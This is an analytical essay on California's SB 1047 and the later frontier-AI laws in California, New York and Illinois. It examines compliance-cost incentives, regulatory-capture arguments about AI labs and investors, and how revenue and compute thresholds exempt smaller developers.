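SB 1047 would have given developers a similar reason to keep the cost of a training run below $100 million. A company planning a $103 million run would have considered cutting it to get below that threshold. A simple calculation suggests that some companies with much larger plans might have done the same.

Suppose that a model's revenue grows with the square root of what the developer spends on training, so four times the spending brings in twice the revenue. Garicano and colleagues use the same kind of curve for hiring in a worked example. Suppose also that a startup would make the most profit from a $150 million run, which would bring in $300 million and leave $150 million after paying for the run. A $100 million run would bring in about $245 million and leave $145 million. Making the run a third smaller lowers profit by only about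 $5 million, because the last $50 million of training brings in about $55 million. If compliance costs more than $5 million, the smaller run is the better choice.

The table gives the largest planned training run that a developer would cut to $100 million at each of three compliance costs. It counts only one year of compliance costs and assumes that computing is cheap enough for the dollar threshold to determine whether the bill covers a model. At $2 per H100-hour, the operation threshold would determine coverage instead, and the developer could spend about $140 million before reaching it.

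| Compliance cost | Largest planned run worth cutting to $100 million |
|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $126 million |
| $5 million | $150 million |
| $20 million | $209 million |

A company that needed a $300 million training run would not have cut it. By the same arithmetic, cutting the run would have reduced its profit by about $54 million, far more than compliance could plausibly have cost.

The square-root assumption probably exaggerates bunching at the frontier. If customers mostly want the best model, a developer that trains a slightly worse one could lose most of its sales, so it would rather pay for the audits. Better algorithms, however, encourage bunching. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a developer with equally good methods might lose little by staying below that threshold.

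Staying below SB 1047's threshold would also have limited a company less than staying below 50 employees does in France. A French company with 49 workers can't hire anyone else without reaching the threshold. An AI startup could have trained three $95 million models in a year, hired hundreds of people and earned billions without becoming a developer under the bill. The limit would have put it at a disadvantage only if it needed a larger model to compete. If it cut spending on its best model from $150 million to $100 million to stay under the limit, it would have competed against Google with a weaker product, while Google would have had no reason to shrink a $1 billion training run.

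Companies that fine-tune other developers' covered models would have had an even stronger reason to stay below the threshold, because theirs was only $10 million. With computing at about 50 cents per H100-hour, a $15 million project would have crossed it. Under the same square-root assumption, cutting that project to about $10 million would have reduced the startup's profit by only around $500,000. Almost any startup in that position would have reduced its spending unless compliance were very cheap.

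## Whether large AI companies stood to gain: the regulatory-capture argument

Critics who called SB 1047 regulatory capture sometimes meant that large AI companies had sought the bill to hold back competitors, and sometimes only that it would have favored those companies, whether or not they wanted it. A law can help a large company that never asked for it. After the GDPR took effect, for example, many websites dropped smaller suppliers and kept Google, although no regulator had told them to.

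The companies' statements and actions in 2024 are good evidence about the first claim but much weaker evidence about the second, because a company can oppose a law that hurts its smaller rivals even more.

### Why an industry might want rules

The classic source for the regulatory-capture argument is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler thought an industry could use the state to collect subsidies, keep out new rivals, weaken substitutes for its products or fix prices. Control over entry avoids a drawback of subsidies, which draw new companies into the industry to claim a share.

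His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a new major airline start since 1938. He also cited the railroads, which fought the young trucking industry of the 1930s partly through state weight limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

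SB 1047 would have created no licensing regime, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out, so a startup that had met the bill's requirements could have begun training without anyone's approval. Any protection for large companies would have had to come from the cost of meeting those requirements.

Stigler's famous line is also too strong. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler accepted that the state sometimes imposes rules on an industry that doesn't want them, and that small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent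 of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. A bill that spared small companies and put its duties on large ones fits this part of the theory better than it fits the famous line.

Rules that help an industry often have sincere supporters too. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gave the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to close. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government, he was surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of costly ones. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) called the theory "crude", but it suggests checking whether people who would profit from a rule act as though they want it. The groups that sponsored SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes fit the Baptists' role well,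 but it is harder to find anyone who fits the bootleggers' role.

The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version of Stigler's view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman accepts that a safety rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition. Proving a new drug safe and effective is so expensive that established companies manage it far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was meant to make American banks safer, led many smaller ones to leave the business. Both rules could have had these effects even if large companies never asked for them, so the examples support only the second claim about SB 1047.

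### When a large company gains

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs, as long as it raises its competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule adds one cent to a large company's cost per unit and three cents to everyone else's. If the others raise their prices by three cents, the large company can do the same and earn two cents more on each unit, even if no competitor goes out of business.

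An audit under SB 1047 would have cost the same however many questions a model answered, so a company that had already paid for one would have had little reason to raise its prices. The bill would have helped large labs mainly if it had stopped other companies from offering a comparable model at all.

A lab would have gained if weaker competition from its rivals raised its profit by more than its own cost of compliance. If compliance cost $5 million a year, as assumed earlier, and the lab kept half of each additional dollar of sales as profit, it would break even with another $10 million in sales a year. That is very little for a company with billions of dollars in sales.

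But the lab would have to gain those sales from competitors that the bill deterred. Suppose that one startup would have trained a covered model and sold $100 million of access to it a year. The bill raises the chance that the startup gives up by 10 percentage points, and if it does, the lab gains a third of its customers. The lab can then expect about $3.3 million in extra sales and $1.7 million in extra profit a year, which still leaves it with an overall loss of about $3.3 million a year. It would break even if there were three such startups.

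I have no real figures to put in their place, so the amounts are only illustrative.

In the case of a single startup, the lab loses money and has good reason to oppose the bill, but the bill still makes the startup more likely to give up. This harms competition even though no large company wanted that result.

The closed labs could have gained much more if Meta had pulled back from open models, because sales to businesses that had to switch might easily have exceeded $10 million.

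If large labs had sought the bill, they would likely have supported it, at least in private, and asked for changes that burdened smaller companies. The strongest support would likely have come from labs that sold closed models, and the strongest objections from a newcomer about to cross the bill's threshold. If the bill favored large companies without their having sought it, they could have taken almost any position on it, so the evidence has to come from compliance costs, open models and customers' behavior.

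### Where the large AI companies stood

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June list of registered supporters included no company then training frontier models.

Meta's opposition is easy to explain, because it published its models' weights. OpenAI and Google are a better test of the regulatory-capture argument, because both sold access to closed models and stood to gain if Meta pulled back from publishing weights, but they also opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

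Elon Musk's position was also the opposite of what the regulatory-capture argument predicts. He wrote in August that California should probably pass the bill, even though his company xAI was a newcomer, about a year old and on its way to training a model above the threshold. Musk may have hoped the rules would slow the companies xAI was trying to catch, but his support was at least consistent with his earlier views, since he had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

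The Chamber of Progress also made a capture argument. It told the committee that the bill gave special treatment to the largest companies' models and to "derivative" models built on them, which would lead to fewer new models and "entrench the largest incumbent players". At the time, the bill exempted derivatives from most of its requirements, so a company would have had a legal reason to adapt a covered model rather than train a new one of the same size. But the original models were not exempt, and a company could also avoid the requirements by training a new model for less than $100 million.

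The companies that opposed SB 1047 might still have wanted protection from competition, but through a different rule. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. That proposal was much closer to Stigler's airline board than anything in SB 1047, although Altman also said that regulation should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating. A company could want a licensing rule that keeps competitors out and still dislike a law that exposes it to lawsuits. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 therefore doesn't show what Altman's proposal was for, and the proposal doesn't show that OpenAI wanted the bill.

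Large labs might also have wanted the same kind of rule at the federal level. A single federal law would spare them from following 50 different state laws, and it could still burden smaller rivals. This explains why a lab might oppose a state bill it would otherwise like, but on this account the lab did not seek SB 1047.

The little evidence there is suggests that large AI companies' opposition to SB 1047 was not just for show. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

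Critics had also suspected that AI companies warned of catastrophe to win rules that would protect them from competition. In 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, the center's political arm sponsored SB 1047. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, and Anthropic withheld its support.

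### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic is the most plausible candidate for the bootlegger, because it had the most influence on the bill's final form and came closest to endorsing it. In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic wrote that it did not support the current text but would if lawmakers made all its proposed changes.

It wanted California to replace most of the advance rules with what it called deterrence. Companies would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the state would not decide what went in it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

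| Anthropic's request | Enrolled bill | Effect of the request on smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cover fine-tuning only above $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Added the $10 million floor but not the 10% test | Would exempt more of them |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it and moved some of its powers to another agency | Would remove a source of fees and uncertainty |
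| Let the state raise the compute threshold | Let the state raise or lower it | Would free some companies near the line |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Kept 72 hours | Would help small teams that train covered models |
| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | Kept them | Would mainly help cloud companies |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices | Dropped it | Would remove a protection for buyers |

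Most of these requests would have eased burdens on small companies as well as on Anthropic. Anthropic asked for more leniency on fine-tuning than the Legislature granted. For a covered model that cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's proposed cost threshold for fine-tuning would have been $50 million, compared with $10 million in the enrolled bill. A company trying to burden competitors would have had no reason to ask for a higher threshold.

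Anthropic warned in a letter that the Frontier Model Division, which could also have charged developers fees, had such wide latitude that it might harm "the startup ecosystem" as well as frontier developers. Startup advocates had made similar complaints, so the letter was one of several pressures behind the August amendments.

On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway" between the original and the company's own proposal. It now believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. It expected the bill to affect large labs like itself while "largely exempting smaller players". Anthropic's assessment was favorable, but cautious for a company that would have gained a protected market if the regulatory-capture argument were right.

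The case that Anthropic stood to gain against other large labs is stronger. Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then have few new costs, while competitors would have to catch up. Anthropic had published the industry's first policy for managing catastrophic risk, and in its August letter it complained that some companies still had none. SB 1047 would have required those companies to write one.

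Shared liability would also have been easier on a lab with closed models than on Meta, which couldn't control weights that people had downloaded. Anthropic's proposal could therefore have hurt startups by making open models riskier to release, even though it imposed no duties on them. But OpenAI and Google also had safety policies and closed models, and they still opposed the bill, so this advantage can't have seemed very large to them.

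### The rule on prices

One change Anthropic requested, the removal of section 22605, took a protection away from smaller companies. In the July text, that section required labs and cluster operators to publish uniform prices and prohibited "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity in determining price or access".

The prices had to be uniform only for a given quality and quantity, so discounts for large orders would have remained legal. If a lab had charged $10 per million tokens for small orders and $6 for very large ones, a startup would still have paid more per token than a bank that bought a hundred times as much. But the lab could not have quietly charged $15 to a startup whose programming tool competed with its own.

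The rule on access might have mattered more. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the AI programming startup Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf. A startup in that position could have asked the attorney general to treat the reduction as noncompetitive. It might not have succeeded, because the bill didn't define the term and applied the rule only to covered models. The price schedule was also subject to the lab's terms of service, and the startup could not have sued under the bill itself.

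Anthropic objected that the section requiring sellers to publish their prices had nothing to do with catastrophic risk and might have "unintended consequences for market dynamics". Both points are reasonable. Under such a rule, each seller can see what the others charge, and none can win a customer with a secret discount. In a market with three or four large labs, this could keep prices high. Stigler listed help with price-fixing among the things industries want from the state.

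Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It sold access to its models and bought computing power from Amazon and Google, both of which had invested in it. Published prices would have limited its freedom to negotiate private deals as a seller and perhaps as a buyer. The enrolled bill omits the section, skipping from 22604 to 22606. Of the changes Anthropic requested and got, this one best fits the regulatory-capture argument, though it removed a rule that restrained large companies rather than adding one that kept new companies out.

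### What the investors stood to gain

a16z and Y Combinator said they were defending startups, and they deserve the same scrutiny as the labs. An investor in young companies does benefit when it is easy to challenge large ones. But by August 2024 a16z had also invested in xAI and Mistral, which trained large models and might soon have had duties under the bill. It would have had a reason to oppose SB 1047 even if the bill had done nothing to competition.

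Y Combinator had less directly at stake, because few of the companies it funds could expect to afford a $100 million training run soon. Its main interest was in cheap, plentiful models for its startups to build on, so its concern that the bill would hurt open models deserves more weight than its warnings that developers could go to jail.

Investors would have opposed the bill if it had protected large labs, but also if they simply wanted their companies to face less regulation, so their opposition can't show which was true. An accusation of capture can also be a lobbying tool. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a LessWrong post, is named for cases in which industries "cry 'regulatory capture' in order to oppose regulation". Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some such accusations and cite a16z among their examples. One of their interviewees recalled the firm's 2023 announcement that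 it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology. Many elected officials took it to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI.

Startups seek favorable rules too. Two interviewees brought up Mistral, whose cofounder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. Exempting a small company may be good policy, but a company that lobbies for its own exemption is exerting the kind of influence that critics object to in large labs.

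### Influence over the regulator

Large labs that opposed the bill in 2024 might still have turned it to their advantage if it had become law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who lack expertise then ask the dominant companies for it. Frontier AI met all three conditions.

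The enrolled bill would have required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors and issue guidance to developers. Large labs could have sent far more specialists to the agency's consultations than a startup with 23 employees, and might have steered the agency toward tests they already ran.

The bill included some protection against regulatory capture. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the agency's regulations, and its members could not have a financial interest in a company it regulated. Employees of frontier labs often own shares in them, so the member from the AI industry would probably have had to come from outside those labs. A founder of a company too small for the bill to cover might have qualified.

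The bill's dollar thresholds would also have limited the harm from regulatory capture, because even an agency entirely under the labs' influence could have made compliance harder only for newcomers large enough to be covered.

### Research on capture and later accusations

Academic research gives little support to the idea that AI companies mainly want strict rules to keep others out. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, around the time Wiener introduced SB 1047. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said that AI developers had not yet made enough commercial progress to be building barriers against competitors. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about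 billion-dollar training runs".

These experts were a small group, recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, and none then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. Still, the second expert's reasoning is consistent with the figures on compliance costs. If a training run costs a billion dollars, a few million more is unlikely to determine which companies enter the market.

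Wei and colleagues also define capture more strictly than most people who use the word, requiring both industry influence and a result that harms the public interest. On that definition, a law that made every lab test whether its models could help with biological weapons would be capture if the labs had shaped the law and the tests did more to exclude competitors than to prevent attacks. The fact that Anthropic already ran such tests would not be enough to make the law capture.

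Later work found a similar pattern. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 cases of industry influence in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The most common forms of influence were arguing that regulation stifles innovation and breaking or stretching existing laws. News coverage is a poor guide to what lobbyists do in private, and the researchers chose events at which companies had reason to resist new rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by a writer more skeptical of government regulation, also observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new protections from competition.

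Anthropic continued to face the accusation after SB 1047. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This is a good answer for startups that build on Claude, but it doesn't cover those that train competing models, which are the ones that barriers to entry would keep out.

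A year later, Anthropic faced complaints from both sides. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Anthropic's bill would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

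Sacks, who had left the White House by then, complained that the draft would eventually reach much smaller startups. That complaint is stronger against the draft than it was against SB 1047, because the draft's compute threshold was only a tenth as high. But the lower threshold would also cover more of Anthropic's own models. According to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so they would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold.

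## How later laws exempted smaller companies, and what followed

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention startups, competition, open models or the cost of compliance. The closest he came was saying that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

His main complaint was instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. A law based on those objections could easily cover more small companies than SB 1047 did. Tulip Trials, the healthcare startup that relied on open models, would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it might have had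 some under a law that covered sensitive uses such as healthcare.

The veto is therefore poor evidence that Newsom accepted the startup objection, though he may have had reasons he left out of the message. He also chose Fei-Fei Li, one of the objection's best-known proponents, to help lead the group that would advise the state on what to do next.

### How the exemption grew

In its final report, published in June 2025, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models had doubts about both of the obvious ways to decide which developers a law should cover. It thought training compute worked best as an easy first filter for picking out developers to examine more closely. It was warier of tests based on the developer, such as its size, because they could miss small companies with powerful models, like DeepSeek, and cover huge companies from other industries that were only trying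 out AI.

Wiener based SB 53 on the group's recommendations. The version of 8 July 2025 set a single threshold of 10^26 training operations, with no dollar figure. A draft finding stated that this threshold covered only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their models. That was already doubtful, because 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour, and the cost would fall further as computing got cheaper.

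On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) took up amendments that added a second test, annual revenue above $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in its own proposal, published nine days earlier. The committee presented the change as a response to the working group's doubts about compute, but revenue is the kind of test the group had warned against.

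By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The California State Assembly's analysis of the later amendments describes them as a response to opponents' concerns. They also:

- dropped the yearly outside audits that would have begun in 2030;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- gave developers below the revenue threshold a much lighter set of duties;
- took away the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered.

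The last change addressed Engine's earlier fear that officials would keep lowering the threshold. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" as one that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

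A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages and kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. According to the Assembly's analysis, the fines apply only to large developers.

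### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The original version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. The act also counted some models distilled from a frontier model, which SB 1047 would probably have missed.

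Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same two tests as California's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Cooley explains that the amendments removed the rule on distilled models, the yearly audit, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York also exempts accredited colleges in the state doing academic research. California's law has no such exemption, although Li had warned that SB 1047 would harm universities.

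Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* repeats parts of California's text almost word for word, and its thresholds are the same. The main difference, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after the requirement takes effect will have 90 days before it must comply.

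| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Money threshold for the full duties | $100 million of computing, or $10 million for fine-tuning | $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue | $500 million in yearly revenue |
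| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

New York and Illinois will also require large developers, but not smaller frontier developers, to file ownership details and pay a share of the regulator's costs. In New York, as in California, only large developers can be fined. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) points out that New York also bans smaller developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but has no means of enforcing the ban against them.

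### Three companies under each test

Suppose a research laboratory has spent $600 million of its investors' money on one training run and sells nothing yet. At $2 per H100-hour, the run used about 4 × 10^26 operations. A software company earns $2 billion a year and trains small models for $5 million each. A tutoring startup earns $3 million a year and has spent $200,000 fine-tuning an open model whose original training took more than 10^26 operations.

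| Company | Training-cost test (SB 1047) | Compute and revenue tests (SB 53) | Revenue test alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue | Full duties | Light duties | No duties |
| Profitable software company | No duties | No duties | Full duties |
| Startup that fine-tunes | No duties | Probably no duties | No duties |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most in how they treat a new AI laboratory with low sales. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on such a laboratory before training began, while SB 53 requires little more than a short report until the laboratory's sales pass $500 million. Magic, the startup with 23 employees, was such a company in 2024. Under SB 53, a newcomer avoids most of the fixed costs that Midha had likened to a regressive tax, while Google pays them.

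Exempting smaller companies leaves a gap in safety. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if nobody has paid to use it. The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need another law. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked dangerous models from outside the top tier applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. This suggests that he objected more to how much SB 1047 required than to which companies it covered, although he did not say so in his veto message.

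The software company has no duties under either law because its models are too small. Only a law that tested revenue but not compute would cover it. SB 53 therefore avoids most of the problems the working group expected with big companies from other industries, since a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations is unlikely to be just experimenting with AI.

The tutoring startup's position was clearer under SB 1047, which had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. SB 53 adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training. The better reading is that $200,000 of fine-tuning still doesn't make the startup a frontier developer, because the law defines one as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model, and the startup itself uses far less. New York's wording is the same, and Cooley still advises companies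 that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. If a court counted the original training against the startup, its low revenue would keep it out of the upper tier.

Falling computing prices are a bigger problem under the new laws than they would have been under SB 1047, because none of the three sets a minimum training cost. At 50 cents per H100-hour, a company could reach 10^26 operations for $35 million and become a frontier developer, whereas SB 1047's $100 million minimum would have exempted it entirely. Engine's warning that cheap computing would bring in more and more startups is correct for the new laws, but those startups would fall into the lighter tier.

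### What each test encourages companies to do

A training-cost test encourages companies to keep training runs just below the threshold and to argue about which experiments count as part of the final run. A revenue test does neither, because a company could double its training budget and stay in the lighter tier as long as its revenue remained below the threshold.

Few companies would find it worthwhile to hold down their sales to stay below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year and a company keeps half of each additional dollar of sales as profit. It would give up at most $10 million in sales to escape the duties, so only a company with sales between $500 million and $510 million would consider it. SB 53 probably costs less than $5 million a year to follow, which would make the range narrower.

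Delay is a more serious weakness. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that started selling in February and earned $2 billion by December would stay in the lighter tier until January and could release several powerful models before then.

Splitting up would not help a company qualify for the exemption, since the law adds together the revenue of companies under common control. When xAI merged with SpaceX, SpaceX's sales began to count toward xAI's total. But if a large technology company invested in an AI laboratory without controlling it, the investor's revenue would not count toward the laboratory's total.

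The revenue test especially helps startups that publish open models. They give away their main product, so they may train frontier models for years before their sales reach $500 million. The American startups now trying to build alternatives to Chinese open models are training at the frontier with sales below that threshold, or aim to.

### Who still objected

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised its exemptions, writing that startups and smaller companies "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to what it called the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also conceded that a threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models.

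Several founders supported the bill too. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Andreas Stuhlmüller of Elicit, Darius Emrani of Scorecard (which serves companies that build AI agents), and Steve Newman, who had cofounded eight technology startups. Wiener's staff chose these quotations, and Elicit had already backed SB 1047, so the quotations don't show that the new exemption won over many critics.

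Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, NVCA and Engine are not on the Assembly's September list of registered opponents. Their absence could mean that the exemption satisfied them, but it is weak evidence. An organization can object without registering, and the Assembly's analysis warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

The most detailed objection came from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which together represent many large companies. They complained that SB 53 exempted too many small developers. "SB 53 should focus on model risk, not developer size," they wrote, citing DeepSeek and the working group's warning about size tests. They said this was consistent with their position on SB 1047.

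The business groups had a point about safety, but their complaint also suited their largest members, who would have to meet requirements that smaller rivals escaped. In 2024 much of the argument had been over whether a safety bill would burden startups, while a year later these groups objected that a new bill spared them. But the groups also asked for smaller penalties and 60 days to correct violations, so they seem to have wanted lighter rules for large companies at least as much as heavier ones for small companies.

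The groups still raised one objection that matters to startups, asking the state to make clear that a developer was not responsible for models that unrelated people had substantially modified. This was the old argument about open models, but much less was at stake. Wiener's office said that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* likewise found no "downstream liability". Meta might have to describe how it deals with altered copies of a model, but SB 53 would not make it pay if someone used a copy in an attack.

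The broader claim that state AI laws hurt startups persisted despite the exemption. David Sacks repeated it in October 2025, less than a month after Newsom signed SB 53. The claim would be hard to support with SB 53 alone, because a startup has no duties as a developer under that law unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

### What the first year can show

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its results so far provide little evidence for or against the predictions people made about SB 1047.

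Before SB 53 became law, Anthropic already had a safety policy, and it wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. Meta tested Muse Spark Open in 2026 under its own framework. A published framework therefore does not show that the law created much new work for the company. The new work would fall mainly on large developers that previously had no framework or only a vague one.

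Official figures will not show much about costs either. The state's first yearly reports on safety incidents and whistleblowers, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and combine all the companies. The law does not require them to include compliance spending.

A startup below the compute threshold would gain nothing under SB 53 by leaving California, and one just above it would avoid only a short report, so higher rents or taxes would be more likely reasons to leave in 2026. A company also could not escape all three laws just by moving its office, because New York's act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. That rule is clearer than SB 1047's, and it favors Wiener's side of his dispute with a16z over whether a company could avoid regulation by moving to Texas. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes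 that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states.

Venture funding is even harder to interpret. If investment in California's AI companies would have grown by 60 percent in a year and SB 53 reduced the total by 2 percent, investment would still have grown by 56.8 percent, and nobody could detect the law's effect by looking at the total. NVCA's figures for 2020 to 2024 average about $35 billion a year, so a 2 percent reduction would be about $700 million. A single funding round for a large laboratory can be several times as much, so the timing of one deal could hide the law's entire effect or make it look far larger than it was.

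The economists who studied the GDPR dealt with this problem by comparing Europe with the United States. A similar study of SB 53 would need a place where AI investment normally rises and falls with California's. That would be difficult to find, because a few very large laboratories, several of them in California, attract so much of the money. New York's and Illinois's laws will make the comparison harder from 2027. The study would also have to look separately at startups likely to train with more than 10^26 operations, and there may be too few of them for a statistical test.

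Even convincing evidence that SB 53 did no harm would not settle the argument about SB 1047. SB 53 does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models. For a developer that spent $1 billion on training compute, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, compared with $100 million under SB 1047. Meta returned to open models while SB 53 was in force, but SB 53 did not make it liable for other people's copies of those models.

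Illinois will come closer to testing at least the cost of audits, because it will require large developers to pay for them from 2028. The fees may show whether a16z was right to fear the expense. But every company that pays will have more than $500 million in revenue, so someone will still have to estimate what the same audit would cost a startup with 23 employees.
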